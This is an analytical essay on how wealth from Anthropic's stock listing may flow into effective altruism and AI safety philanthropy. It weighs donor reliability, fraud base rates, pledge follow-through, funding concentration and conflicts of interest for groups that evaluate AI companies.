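The thread's opening post suggested that Anthropic's staff might want to spend quickly because they expect AI to make the future unpredictable. It said this spending could exceed $100 billion a year if the company's valuation was high enough. Dickens accepted part of this, saying that even $1 billion would transform the movement's finances if donors spent it within two years.

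Other members expected the giving to be slow. They argued that choosing good grants takes a lot of thought and that the people with the most shares are also the busiest. Some might put off the decision until after advanced AI had arrived. Others might wait on purpose so they would have money to give when the technology reached its most dangerous stage. Transformer notes that Bill Hewlett and Bill Gates set up huge foundations, while Steve Jobs reportedly never took part in public philanthropy.

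In 2022, the best precedent for giving away a large new fortune was Moskovitz and Tuna. Even with professional help, their grants didn't exceed $200 million a year until 2017, five years after Facebook listed. At the same pace, Anthropic's founders would reach their full rate of giving around 2031. The Future Fund moved far faster, but it relied on regranting. A new donor can probably give faster than Moskovitz did without trying to match Bankman-Fried's pace, because the movement has more experienced grantmakers now than in 2011.

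The delay matters more for some causes than for others. Malaria nets will still save lives in 2031, and Peter Singer told Pollard that the new money is "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to make an impact on extreme poverty. Work on making advanced AI safe has a deadline, but nobody knows when it is.

Dickens also expected that the money would not go to the work he considers most useful, which is work toward a global ban on building AI far more capable than people. Those who believe such AI would probably kill everyone mostly don't take jobs at AI companies, and colleagues may change the minds of those who do. On that view, Anthropic's staff could give away all their money and still not help much. Another writer guessed that about 17% of the founders' wealth would go to good AI safety work. That would still be $24 billion at the listing price, about twelve times what the movement's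 donors gave to all causes in 2025.

### Whether the money comes when people need it

Mission hedging assumes that AI shares rise when the need for money rises. *Does EA's funding base have the wrong correlation structure?*, a question posted on the forum, suggests the opposite. If AI goes badly, the need for donations will be greatest and AI shares will probably crash, so a movement that depends on AI wealth will have plenty of money when things go smoothly and little when it most needs it. The post considers the counterargument that AI shares are most likely to fall because AI has turned out less powerful than expected, and therefore less dangerous, but rejects it by pointing to the technical evidence, presumably of fast progress.

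Both arguments are right about some futures. The table sets out four, with a column for money to make AI safe.

| What happens | AI share prices | Value of extra safety money | Does the hedge work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progresses more slowly than investors expected | fall | lower | yes |
| AI progresses quickly and its dangers are still unsolved | rise | higher | yes |
| An AI disaster leads governments to restrict the industry | probably fall | higher | no |
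| AI advances too fast for anyone to respond | rise until they no longer matter | almost none | no |

Hillebrandt anticipated the last of these. He noted the saying that you "cannot short the apocalypse", and warned that the value of a donation might rise with share prices for a while, then fall because it was too late to act. He thought the strategy suited AI best if the takeoff was slow.

The table leaves out ordinary crashes like the one in 2022, which had little to do with the dangers of AI and made donors poorer whether they held technology shares or cryptocurrency. Members have also worried that an AI crash would make people who warn about AI look like alarmists, which could drive away other donors. AI shares were never a hedge for charities that buy malaria nets, since just as many children catch malaria when the shares are low.

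The size of the fortune also weakens the hedge. The good an extra dollar does is roughly proportional to the need divided by the money donors already have. Suppose that AI speeds up, the need for safety work doubles, and the fortunes behind that work grow fivefold because they are all in AI shares. An extra dollar then does only two fifths as much good as before. This mattered little to a small donor who bought AI shares in 2018, when hardly anyone else in the field had any, but a donor with Anthropic shares in 2026 would do better to own something that pays off when other donors have little money.

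Before the listing, one member used similar reasoning to urge Anthropic's donors to sell most of their shares and invest in other things, including other AI companies. They thought the share price would drop by about 8% if holders sold a tenth of the company over six months. That estimate is shaky and came from asking Claude, Anthropic's AI system.

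## How far to trust a donor

A charity that is promised money by a newly rich donor has to decide how much of it to include in its budget. Trusting the donor means believing four things: that the wealth is real, that the donor made it honestly, that the donor will hand it over, and that taking it will not distort the charity's own judgement. Any of these can be false while the others are true. The risk to the charity's judgement depends mostly on what it works on. The record of earlier donors offers some guidance on the other three.

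Bankman-Fried really was handing money over in 2022, but it came from a company that was spending its customers' deposits.

### Whether the wealth is real

Anthropic's shares are a firmer asset than FTX's tokens were, because Anthropic earns growing revenue from its customers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, more than in the first half of the year. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed its listing documents and still had $131 billion of it. It reported a loss of about $80 billion, mainly because notes that investors could turn into shares rose in value. In the first half of the year, the business took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent.

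Anthropic could still be worth much less by the time its donors sell their shares. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) counts $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz puts all of Anthropic's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. If demand for AI grows more slowly than Anthropic expects, the company will still owe a good part of that money.

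The base rate of failure depends heavily on the companies used for comparison. About half of new American businesses close within five years, but most of those are too small for anyone to ask them for a million dollars. Crypto exchanges are a closer match for FTX. In 2013 the computer scientists Tyler Moore and Nicolas Christin looked at 40 bitcoin exchanges that had opened in the previous three years and found that 18 had already closed, with customers often losing their balances. Busy exchanges closed less often than quiet ones, which would have counted in FTX's favour. Even so, anyone who knew this figure had a reason not to rely on one exchange for several years of salaries.

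Anthropic in late 2026 looks more like a large technology company in a boom than a typical start-up, and large technology companies more often suffer a fall in share price than fail. Meta's shares lost about three quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, although the company stayed profitable throughout.

Donors can also be wrong about their own wealth. In December 2008 the New York investment manager Bernard Madoff confessed to running a Ponzi scheme, which pays earlier investors with later investors' money. His clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. The JEHT Foundation, which funded criminal justice reform, announced within days that it would close because its donors had invested with Madoff. Its grantees lost their funding even though they had never dealt with him. The Picower Foundation, which had reported assets of nearly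 $1 billion, also closed.

Checking the character of JEHT's donors would not have helped its grantees, because the donors were Madoff's victims. Someone would have had to ask where the donors kept their money and notice that the same firm both held it and reported its returns. Bankman-Fried's companies had a similar weakness, since he controlled both FTX and the firm that held much of its token.

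### Whether it was honestly made

There is no good count of how many major donors turn out to be frauds, but there are three rough estimates. For one of them, a member of the effective altruism movement looked at start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a well-known American investor in very young companies. Five of its 3,951 companies had faced fraud allegations serious enough to close or badly damage them. Three of those five were among the roughly 400 companies worth more than $100 million, a rate of just under 1%, which the member raised to 1–2% to allow for missed cases. Almost half of all the cases the member listed, including milder ones, involved financial services.

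The same member and a colleague then searched for news of misconduct by people who had signed the Giving Pledge. They checked 115 of the 232 signers before stopping because the search took too long. They found accusations of financial misconduct against 25% of those they checked and counted 10% as convicted. A lawyer rightly objected that the 10% included people who had lost civil cases, which need much less proof than criminal cases and don't result in convictions. Some of the criminal cases also had little to do with the signers' fortunes. For example, a Norwegian businessman received one of the longest prison sentences for illegally obtaining a yacht licence.

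The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales estimated that about 10% of large listed companies commit some kind of securities fraud in any given year, and that only about a third of frauds come to light. But a company that exaggerates its profits usually still has a business, so its shares keep some value. Fraud that destroys a fortune, as at FTX, is much rarer. I would not infer a precise rate from these figures, but a 1% chance of such fraud over the life of a successful young company is a reasonable starting point, with a higher figure for anyone who looks after other people's money.

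Anthropic has more outsiders checking its accounts than FTX had. A company that lists in the United States must publish audited accounts, and investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sold the shares if the offering documents mislead them. Google sells access to Claude through its cloud business, so it can compare some of Anthropic's reported sales with its own records.

None of this rules out fraud, and Enron also published audited accounts. The cover of Anthropic's registration statement carries the standard notice that the regulator has not checked its accuracy. Anthropic is a "controlled company", which lets it skip some Nasdaq rules on independent directors, although a separate trust elects most of its board.

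Honest accounts don't prove that a company has always obeyed the law, either. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The company pays the settlement, which gives the authors no claim on gifts from its staff.

Who paid for a gift partly determines whether creditors could demand it back. FTX's grants came from the company and its affiliates. An Anthropic employee who sells shares on the stock exchange gets cash from another investor, so Anthropic's creditors would have little claim on that cash if the company later went bankrupt. Anthropic's own cash gifts, such as the $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits, are legally closer to FTX's grants, but a company with more than $100 billion in the bank is far from insolvent.

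### What a warning is worth

A charity that hears a complaint about a donor has to decide how much less to trust them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1% of 10,000 newly rich donors, or 100 people, are frauds. Former colleagues complain about half of the frauds and a tenth of the honest donors, so a complaint is five times as likely if the donor is a fraud. That makes 50 complaints about frauds and 990 about honest donors. A donor with a complaint therefore has a 50 in 1,040 chance of being a fraud, or about 5%.

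The answer depends a lot on the initial estimate of fraud. After the collapse, a member of the movement guessed that the fraud rate among crypto exchanges might be 5%. With that estimate, the same complaint raises the chance of fraud to about 21%.

A second complaint as strong as the first would raise the chance from 5% to about 20%, but only if it were independent. The four managers who confronted Bankman-Fried in 2018 had worked in the same office and written their accusations together, so counting them as four warnings would exaggerate the evidence. Hearing that a donor never prepares for meetings should hardly change anyone's mind, because plenty of honest founders don't either. Misreporting numbers to investors is much rarer among honest founders, so an accusation of that should count for more.

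A 5% chance of fraud is far too low to justify accusing a donor, and usually too low to justify refusing a gift. A charity that turned away every donor who faced a complaint like this would refuse about 20 honest donors for each fraudster. Refusing makes sense only if taking a fraudster's money does about 20 times as much harm as an honest gift does good. That could be true of endorsing a donor, which risks the charity's reputation and brings in no money, but it is seldom true of accepting a donation for malaria nets.

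### Whether the donor will give

The best-documented promises come from the Giving Pledge, whose signers agree to give away half of their fortunes, either during their lives or in their wills. The Institute for Policy Studies' *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025) reports that eight of the 22 American signers who had died, or 36%, had kept the promise. Among the living Americans who signed in the first year, only Laura and John Arnold had given away more than half. They had given $4.76 billion and had $2.93 billion left.

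The institute campaigns for taxes on wealth, so it has a reason to stress failure, and some of its totals conflict. It puts the combined fortunes of a group of 22 at $43.4 billion, but those of 14 dead signers within that group at $59 billion. The count of eight is more reliable, though it could rise as the remaining estates are settled.

The figure for living signers is less fair to them. The institute divides what people have given by the sum of their gifts and their remaining wealth. Suppose someone signs with $1 billion and gives $50 million a year for 15 years, while the rest grows by 10% a year. That person has given away three quarters of the original fortune but scores only 22%, because the remaining wealth has grown to about $2.6 billion. Something like this happened to many of the first signers, since the 32 who are still billionaires have nearly four times as much as in 2010.

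Anthropic's founders avoid this problem because they promised 80% of their shares, a number that stays the same when the price rises. Outsiders will also be able to follow some of the gifts because US law requires a listed company's directors and senior officers to report gifts of its shares within two business days.

Few people openly break a giving pledge. Newser's *Billionaires Are Starting to Cool to the Giving Pledge* mentions one signer who withdrew, Brian Armstrong of the crypto exchange Coinbase, and one who rewrote his pledge, Larry Ellison of Oracle. *Peter Thiel is actively convincing billionaires to abandon The Giving Pledge* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the investor has been urging signers to leave. The number of new signers fell to four in 2024 and recovered only to 14 in 2025. Taryn Jensen, the Giving Pledge's interim leader, says many signers have already met their commitments.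 This is hard to check because the organisation doesn't track what its signers give.

Delay is a much more common problem than withdrawal. About 80% of the $206 billion that the first signers have given went to private foundations. In 2023 the foundations of living signers paid out a median of 9.2% of their assets, well above the legal minimum of about 5%. At that rate, a foundation with no investment returns would take around seven years to pay out half its money.

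Signing a pledge is weak evidence of generosity. George Soros never signed the Giving Pledge and has given away 76% of his fortune, while Warren Buffett, who helped found it, has given away 30% of his, according to Fortune (2026). Buffett's 30% comes to more than $60 billion, so a charity can't judge from the percentages who gives the most money.

Members of Founders Pledge promise a share of what they earn from selling their companies. By October 2024 they had promised $10.3 billion and given $1.4 billion, or 14%. That percentage is a poor measure of whether they keep their promises, because the pledges fall due only when a founder sells, and many never will, or will sell for less than their shares once seemed to be worth. A fair test would compare the $1.4 billion with what was due from members who had already sold. The pledges are modest, averaging about 7% of the proceeds, and unlike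 the Giving Pledge they are legally binding.

If the Anthropic founders kept their promises at the same rate as the Giving Pledge signers who have died, two or three of the seven would give everything they promised. They may do better, because they can give away nearly all their shares without losing control of the company and they think the next few years matter unusually much. But they also promised more, 80% instead of the Pledge's half. A reader of *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* had seen surprisingly few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall, and expected most to become more selfish and find reasons to keep the money.

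Even willing donors have a tax reason to spread out their gifts. Another reader there said they would donate only as much each year as they could deduct, which for shares is 30% of income. Someone with an income of $1 million who gives $3 million in shares can deduct $300,000 that year and the same amount in each of the next five years, so $1.2 million of the gift earns no deduction. Anthropic's match covers only gifts to registered charities, so a campaigning group without that status should expect less.

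Outsiders may never find out how much the staff give. The Manifold question about Anthropic money counts only gifts that its author can verify, and leaves out money still in a foundation or donor-advised fund. One trader guessed that $5 billion would reach charities by the end of 2030, but only $500 million of it would be publicly traceable.

### Many donors with the same shares

The usual advice to a charity is to find more donors, which is good advice if the donors fail for separate reasons. Suppose a charity gets a fifth of its budget from each of five donors, and each has a 1% chance per year of failing, whether through bankruptcy, fraud or a change of heart. One donor has a 90.4% chance of lasting ten years. The chance that all five last is 60.5% (0.99^50), so there is about a 40% chance that at least one will fail.

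A charity with a single donor would have only about a 10% chance of that donor failing within ten years, but the failure would cost it its whole budget. Although the average loss is the same with five donors, a charity with five will probably survive losing a fifth of its money, and the chance of all five failing is around one in 125,000.

That comparison stops working when all five donors own the same shares. A fall in the price then affects every gift at once, so the charity is as exposed to that fall as if it had one donor.

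Suppose each donor's yearly giving typically swings by 50% around its average, and the correlation between any two donors' giving is 0.8 because their wealth depends on the same price. With n donors, the swing in the total is the square root of 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 0.5² / n. That is 50% with one donor and still 45% with a hundred. If the hundred donors were independent, it would be 5%.

Having more donors protects a charity if one of them changes their mind, divorces or quarrels with its director. But a charity with thirty Anthropic employees among its donors is still fully exposed to the company's share price.

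A charity that tries to diversify its donors may still depend on Anthropic shares. The company's match comes in its own shares, Jaan Tallinn invested early, and the stake that Moskovitz and Tuna moved to a nonprofit is worth billions. The OpenAI Foundation holds OpenAI shares, but bad news about the demand for AI would probably hurt both companies' shares. The lockups add a timing problem, since most of the staff become free to sell on the same few dates.

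A charity could limit its income from any one company's shares, no matter which donors own them, much as GiveWell limits the operating support it takes from its largest funder.

### When to spend on a promise

Suppose a donor has promised money and the charity must decide whether to expand before it arrives. Let G be the gain from expanding if the money comes, L the loss if it does not, and p the chance that it comes. Expanding is worth it on average when p × G > (1 − p) × L, or equivalently when p > L/(G + L).

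Suppose a donor offers a charity enough money to pay for six new staff. Hiring them now would do good worth $400,000 more than it costs if the money arrives. If it doesn't, the charity will lose $600,000 on severance pay, a broken lease and cuts to its other work. It should hire now only if the chance of payment is above 60%. Say it puts the chance that the wealth is real and will last at 95%, that it was made honestly at 99%, and that the donor will pay on time at 60%. Multiplying these gives a 56% chance of payment, so the charity should wait.

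In the meantime, the charity could do something cheaper by writing job descriptions and finding candidates. This might cost $50,000 and be worth $200,000 if the money comes, because the programme could start months earlier. The charity would gain a net $150,000 if the donor pays and lose $50,000 otherwise, so it needs only a 25% chance of payment to break even, and it should go ahead.

In this example the donor's timing matters far more than the donor's honesty. Being certain that the donor was honest would raise the chance of payment by less than one percentage point, while persuading the donor to pay before the charity hires anyone would raise it from 56% to 94%. The example leaves out clawbacks, and a charity that accounts for them should use the chance that it will receive and keep the money.

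The loss, L, is easy to underestimate. It should include the value of whatever the charity would have to stop doing. If a failed expansion could close the charity, L is the value of everything it does. People who left their jobs in 2022 to start organisations on Future Fund money also bore losses that did not appear in any charity's budget.

### Safeguards

Each belief needs its own protection, and a charity that has taken care of one may still be exposed on the others.

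| Belief | Safeguards | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The wealth is real | Reserves, a limit on income from one company's shares, selling donated shares on arrival | Promised shares lose value before they arrive |
| It was honestly made | Checks on large donors, audited accounts, no public endorsement | A careful fraud passes the checks |
| The donor will give | Payment in advance, a binding pledge, shares already in a donor-advised fund | The fund pays late, or pays someone else |

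Due diligence, or checking a donor before accepting a gift, costs least when it starts with public records. In a recording that surfaced in 2013, the lawyer who later ran compliance at FTX discussed how to obscure a cheating scandal at an online poker site and keep the refunds small. A report connecting this with FTX was available by August 2021. It gave people reason to ask who else was watching the accounts, though it proved nothing about customers' deposits. It would also be useful to check who sits on the company's board, who audits it, and whether the same people hold the money and report its value.

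The member who studied the Giving Pledge doubts that commercial screening services can identify future white-collar criminals, and Effective Ventures has admitted something similar about its own checks. One proposal after the collapse was to refuse large gifts until an outside auditor had examined the donor's finances. It would have been fair to ask this of Bankman-Fried, and a refusal would have been informative. But a proper audit of a company is expensive, few donors would pay for one to give money away, and a charity could reasonably ask only when it was going to depend on the gift.

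Another member argued that spending $10 million on investigating donors would have been worth it even if it had uncovered only FTX. That assumes the investigators would have succeeded where professional investors failed. It also overstates the benefit, because finding the fraud would only have kept people from planning around money that didn't exist and spared the movement some of the publicity.

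Others proposed anonymous prediction markets on scandals, so that people with suspicions could bet on them without making an accusation. One objection was that a corrupt billionaire could bet heavily on their own innocence. Supporters replied that such bets would make it more profitable for anyone who knew better to bet the other way. The Metaculus forecast of a 1.3% chance that FTX would default weakens the case for these markets. Members also asked for an anonymous way to report concerns about donors, which seems more useful. One of them said they had had some small suspicions but saw no way to act on them.

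Reserves protect a charity whatever causes a donor to fail. A simple rule is to hold enough to cover the largest donor's share of the budget for as long as it would take to replace that donor or wind the work down. A charity that spends $3 million a year, gets 40% of it from one donor and would need nine months would hold $900,000. Charities could save money by sharing a reserve, as households share the cost of fire insurance. But a shared reserve runs out if everyone needs it in the same month, as the Future Fund's grantees would have in November 2022.

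A charity can sue to enforce a binding pledge, but hardly any would sue a living donor, whose friends are often its next prospective donors. The pledge may be more useful after the donor dies, because it can bind the estate, and most Giving Pledge signers who have died had fallen short of their pledges. It is little help if the donor has gone bankrupt, since the charity would be one more creditor.

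Moving shares into a donor-advised fund removes the risk that the donor will take them back, and if the fund sells them, a fall in the share price is no longer a risk either. After the collapse, one member suggested asking billionaires to put their wealth into separate entities before anyone planned grants from it, partly to prove their commitment. Dario Amodei's transfer of 4.6 million shares is a small step of this kind. It is good evidence that he is willing to part with money, but it doesn't show whether or when any particular charity will receive some.

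### The cost of too much caution

After FTX, charities could easily become too careful and hold too much in reserve when their work is urgent. At roughly $5,000 to save a life, a malaria charity that keeps an extra $1 million in the bank saves about 200 fewer people that year. It may save as many later, but not the people who die in the meantime.

Some grantees also lost less by taking FTX's money than they repaid. Effective Ventures returned $26.8 million, but it would never have had that money without the gifts. Its other losses included more than $750,000 in legal fees, about 3% of the sum it returned, as well as staff time and damage to its reputation. Grantees that had already spent the money and had no other donors were much worse off, and a small reserve would have helped them more than refusing the money in 2022.

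Heavy demands on donors may also put off honest people rather than frauds. A busy, honest founder may give instead to a university that asks no questions, while a fraud who wants respectability will fill in every form. Checks that grow with the size of the gift and the charity's dependence on it lose fewer honest donors than one strict rule for everyone.

A charity should be more careful about relying on a donor if it cannot stop spending quickly. GiveDirectly can send less cash in any month when donations fall, though it would be left with some unused phones. A research institute that persuades twenty people to leave secure jobs cannot reverse that as easily, so it should have their first year's pay in the bank before they resign.

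## Donors whose wealth depends on what their grantees judge

A donor who is solvent, honest and prompt can still be bad for a grantee's judgement. The risk is small for a charity that hands out malaria nets, since nobody asks it whether an AI system is safe. It is much greater for groups that test AI systems, investigate accidents, report on the industry or advise governments about it, because many of the people keenest to fund these groups own shares in the companies the groups assess.

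Anthropic has already run into this problem. In February 2026 it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous AI, to recommend that large AI companies let independent bodies review their safety claims. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, pointed out online that Anthropic's staff could be "a major source of donations" for the nonprofits likely to do the reviewing, Transformer reports. A reviewer could therefore own no shares in Anthropic, as the rule seems to require, and still depend on donations from people who do.

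### How a gift can change a judgement

Donors can influence their grantees' judgment without making threats. Suppose a group that tests AI models hopes Anthropic's staff will give it $2 million a year once they can sell their shares, and its director puts the chance of that at 60%. The director has time for one project this spring, either a test that Anthropic's safety team has requested or a report arguing that no company should be training models this powerful. If the director thinks the report would cut the chance of the gift to 40%, publishing it has an expected cost of $400,000 a year. The director may choose the test for a good reason, such as that somebody will use the results, and never notice the financial incentive.

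After a few such choices, staff stop proposing the report even if they think it should exist. Some also say less in public, since the donors read the same forums and go to the same parties. Donors' advisers may hold back too. An adviser who works for both an Anthropic engineer and a retired banker might not tell the banker about a campaign to pause AI development, in case the engineer feels that their own gifts free up the banker's money for it.

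The field can shift even if nobody changes their mind or keeps quiet. Suppose half of its budget goes to groups that want binding limits on AI companies and half to groups whose work the companies find useful. If donors increase the first half by 10% a year and the second by 50%, the groups that want limits will have about 17% of the money after five years. They may still say exactly what they think, but they will employ a much smaller share of the people in the field.

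The last stage is a loss of public trust, which doesn't require any bias. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, announced a hard mathematics test called FrontierMath in November 2024. It did not disclose until December that OpenAI had paid for the test and could see most of the problems. By then OpenAI was advertising its new model's score on the test. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems had not known who was paying. Nobody showed that OpenAI had misused its access, but people doubted the score anyway, and Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open.

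A member of the effective altruism movement compared the situation to a drug company funding the institute that tests its drugs. This is a problem even if the drugs work and the researchers are honest, because the funding makes it harder for the institute to say that a drug doesn't work.

### Who pays for AI safety work

Most grant money for AI safety comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a running list of grantmakers, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million of the roughly $550 million that the listed funders gave in 2025, or 72%, and will give $1 billion of about $1.8 billion in 2026, or 56%. These estimates are rough and count some money twice, but Coefficient Giving's own figures are similar. In its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of that work reports $351 million for technical safety, security and training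 in 2025, and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Several of the other funders also made money from AI, so the fall from 72% to 56% reflects less diversification than it suggests. Tallinn, Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research all invested in Anthropic's first large funding round. Tallinn funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Schmidt funds Schmidt Sciences, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research is now called Macroscopic Ventures. Together with Coefficient Giving, these three funders account for about 85% of the bulletin's 2025 total. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, should add $250 million in 2026. About four fifths of the money expected that year comes from funders who invested early in Anthropic or own part of OpenAI, though some of the early investors may have since sold their Anthropic shares.

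Some grantees depend on one funder far more than the field as a whole does. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists every gift of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving's gifts since 2022 add up to $47.8 million, about 96% of the total for gifts with a stated amount, and the others come to $2.2 million. Epoch AI also earns fees from companies and governments, but doesn't publish how much.

Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, gives the most hostile account of these ties in what he called an audit of the company's finances, posted in September. He writes that Good Ventures holds Anthropic shares whose value grew from $500 million to over $7.7 billion in about 16 months. He argues that the same money pays for both METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and the Tarbell Center, which supports journalism about AI. He concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll" and that the warnings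 about AI are a business model.

The growth in the shares is plausible, since Anthropic's valuation rose about sixteenfold over roughly that period. The claim about METR is wrong as stated. METR has never accepted money from AI companies, and the long list of supporters it names does not include Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. The list does include Schmidt Sciences and grants recommended by Tallinn's fund, so METR has some support from early Anthropic investors, but that is far from being on the payroll. Bass's claim about Tarbell, which publishes Transformer, is better supported, since Transformer names Coefficient Giving as its primary funder. But the theory that Anthropic's success created the warnings reverses the order of events, since Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed.

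### Complaints from both sides

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund it "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Elmore thinks the money makes the field too gentle, while Bass thinks it makes the field too alarmist. Both could be right if funders' money encouraged loud warnings about AI but mild treatment of Anthropic. Another member of the movement described almost the same risk, that groups would go easy on Anthropic, attack OpenAI extra hard and slant their policy proposals in Anthropic's favour. One could check this by comparing how the same group treats similar failures at the two companies, but nobody seems to have done so.

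A refusal to fund PauseAI is weak evidence on its own, because a funder that thought the campaign was ineffective would also refuse. Coefficient Giving's main donor doesn't fund much of the work that is unrelated to Anthropic either. In early 2025, *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities* listed some of these gaps, including political campaigns, which foundations can't legally support, and most theoretical research on how AI agents reason. It also listed more than 20 think tanks outside the United States that didn't want to seem influenced by an American organisation.

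Tallinn's giving is better evidence, and it suggests the opposite. According to the bulletin, the causes he wants to fund include speed limits on AI, committees with a veto over it, and off-switches. He owns shares in Anthropic, so any of these could cost him a fortune.

OpenAI's staff have also made political donations that go against their employer's politics. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that the donations lined up with the politics of Anthropic, OpenAI's direct competitor. According to Transformer, Anthropic's own staff gave $401,250 to candidates who support AI safety rules. Those donations are weaker evidence of independence, because Anthropic funds the same cause.

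People in the field have also criticized Anthropic despite the prospect of a windfall. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes prominent safety researchers breaking openly with the company in the months before its listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". On the day the shares began trading, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters against using AI to build more powerful AI. Moskovitz, who used to attend Anthropic's board meetings as a non-voting observer, has posted several times that the company and AI in general are moving too fast, according to the New York Times report that Jacobine quotes.

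Criticism of Anthropic is easy to find, but that doesn't show how many people kept quiet. One of the best-known speakers at the protest, Jacob Coxon, had already resigned from the company. It matters more whether people who still hope for a grant speak up.

One writer in the movement predicts that, if the worry is justified, money from Anthropic shares will make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years, and groups that call for binding limits on AI companies will grow more slowly than the rest. The first could happen quickly. If the founders gave AI safety 1% of their pledged $112 billion each year, that alone would be nearly 39% of the total when added to the 2026 figure. But this would show only that the nonprofits depend on Anthropic money, not that the money creates bias. The second prediction is the better test, although groups calling for limits could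 also grow slowly because they are unpopular or badly run.

### What the groups accept

AI safety groups have very different rules about whose money they take. METR's have become stricter over time. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from staff at AI companies, provided the donors weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. In March 2026 METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major decisions about risk, and that it was even stricter in practice. Now it can't accept a gift made by, or at the direction of, any employee of a leading AI company.

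The table shows the main approaches. Epoch AI's rules come from its funders page, and Apollo Research's come from its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). The AI Now Institute entry comes from Longterm Wiki's *AI Now Institute* page, and the rest come from Transformer and METR.

| Group | Work | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their staff |
|---|---|---|---|
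| METR | tests AI systems for dangerous abilities | refuses, but uses free access to models | refuses |
| Epoch AI | measures AI progress | accepts fees for joint projects | no stated limit |
| Apollo Research | evaluates AI systems | charges a market rate, refuses other grants | no stated rule |
| Tarbell Center | supports journalism about AI | refuses from leading AI developers | refuses for now |
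| AI Now Institute | studies AI's effects on society | refuses all corporate money | no stated rule |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR AI, MIRI | research and advocacy | not stated | no published policy in March 2026 |

Epoch AI and Apollo Research treat companies as customers, much as an accounting firm treats the businesses it audits. Apollo Research won't accept pay that depends on its findings, and it keeps any employee with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Epoch AI, whose past clients include Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, asks for full editorial control over anything it publishes. It also puts part of its reserves into AI and semiconductor shares, as a form of mission hedging. Because Epoch AI reports on whether AI progress is speeding up, its findings could affect the price of shares it owns.

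A fee for an agreed piece of work may be safer than a gift, because the contract says what the company gets and the relationship is public. A grantee hoping for a gift can only guess what might please the donor.

Refusing the money has a drawback too, because it leaves METR with less to spend on researchers. Barnes explained that METR has to compete with AI companies for them, because the companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they trained their models, and that fundraising limits how many it can hire. An independent evaluator that can't afford people who understand the models will miss things. METR can manage because other donors value its independence. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. Few small groups could replace the lost money as easily. METR also still depends on the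 companies for free use of their models, which Barnes listed among its conflicting incentives.

### Grantees who court donors

Grantees can mislead donors, just as donors can distort what grantees say. Pollard describes nonprofits hoping to steer some of the new wealth towards causes from global health to animal welfare. It makes sense for any one charity to approach an Anthropic engineer directly. But if several hundred do it, each needs fundraisers to keep up with the others, and the engineer, who may already work 60 to 80 hours a week, has to judge several hundred pitches.

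An adviser to major donors on farm animal welfare has described how competition like this leads to dishonesty. A charity that wants to reduce the suffering of chickens presents its project as climate policy because the donor cares about the climate. Someone requests a meeting for advice on a new project, then asks for money. Old friends of one foundation employee began to listen more closely, agree more often and laugh more at the employee's jokes. Most of this is minor, but donors who catch a few cases stop believing honest applicants too, and then have to check everything themselves or stop giving.

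The social ties are already close. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. People also move between the funders and the company. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) announced Carlsmith's move, after almost seven years, from the largest funder of AI safety to a job helping to design Claude's character. None of this is improper, but a researcher who criticises Anthropic may be criticising a former colleague, a possible employer and a possible donor at once.

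### Funds, and the people to run them

The adviser's solution was for most staff to give through pooled funds, in which professionals choose the grants for many donors. From conversations with staff, the adviser thought most would prefer that anyway. A pooled fund also makes it harder for donors to influence a group that judges their employer, because the group doesn't know whom to please and one unhappy donor can't easily cut off its funding. METR accepts money from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, and the wording of its rule seems to allow some of that money to come from AI company staff, as long as they didn't choose METR.

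One reader objected that there are few such funds and their staff think alike, so using them for everything would leave a few dozen people in charge of most of the movement's money. The reader preferred something like the Future Fund's regranting. The adviser replied that regranting probably also wastes a lot of money. Both points seem right, and which approach is better depends on the cause. A fund that chooses between malaria charities can compare their results, so it matters less if its staff share similar views. In AI safety, nobody can yet count the catastrophes avoided, and grantmakers have to rely on the judgement of people they consider experts, many of whom work at the AI companies.

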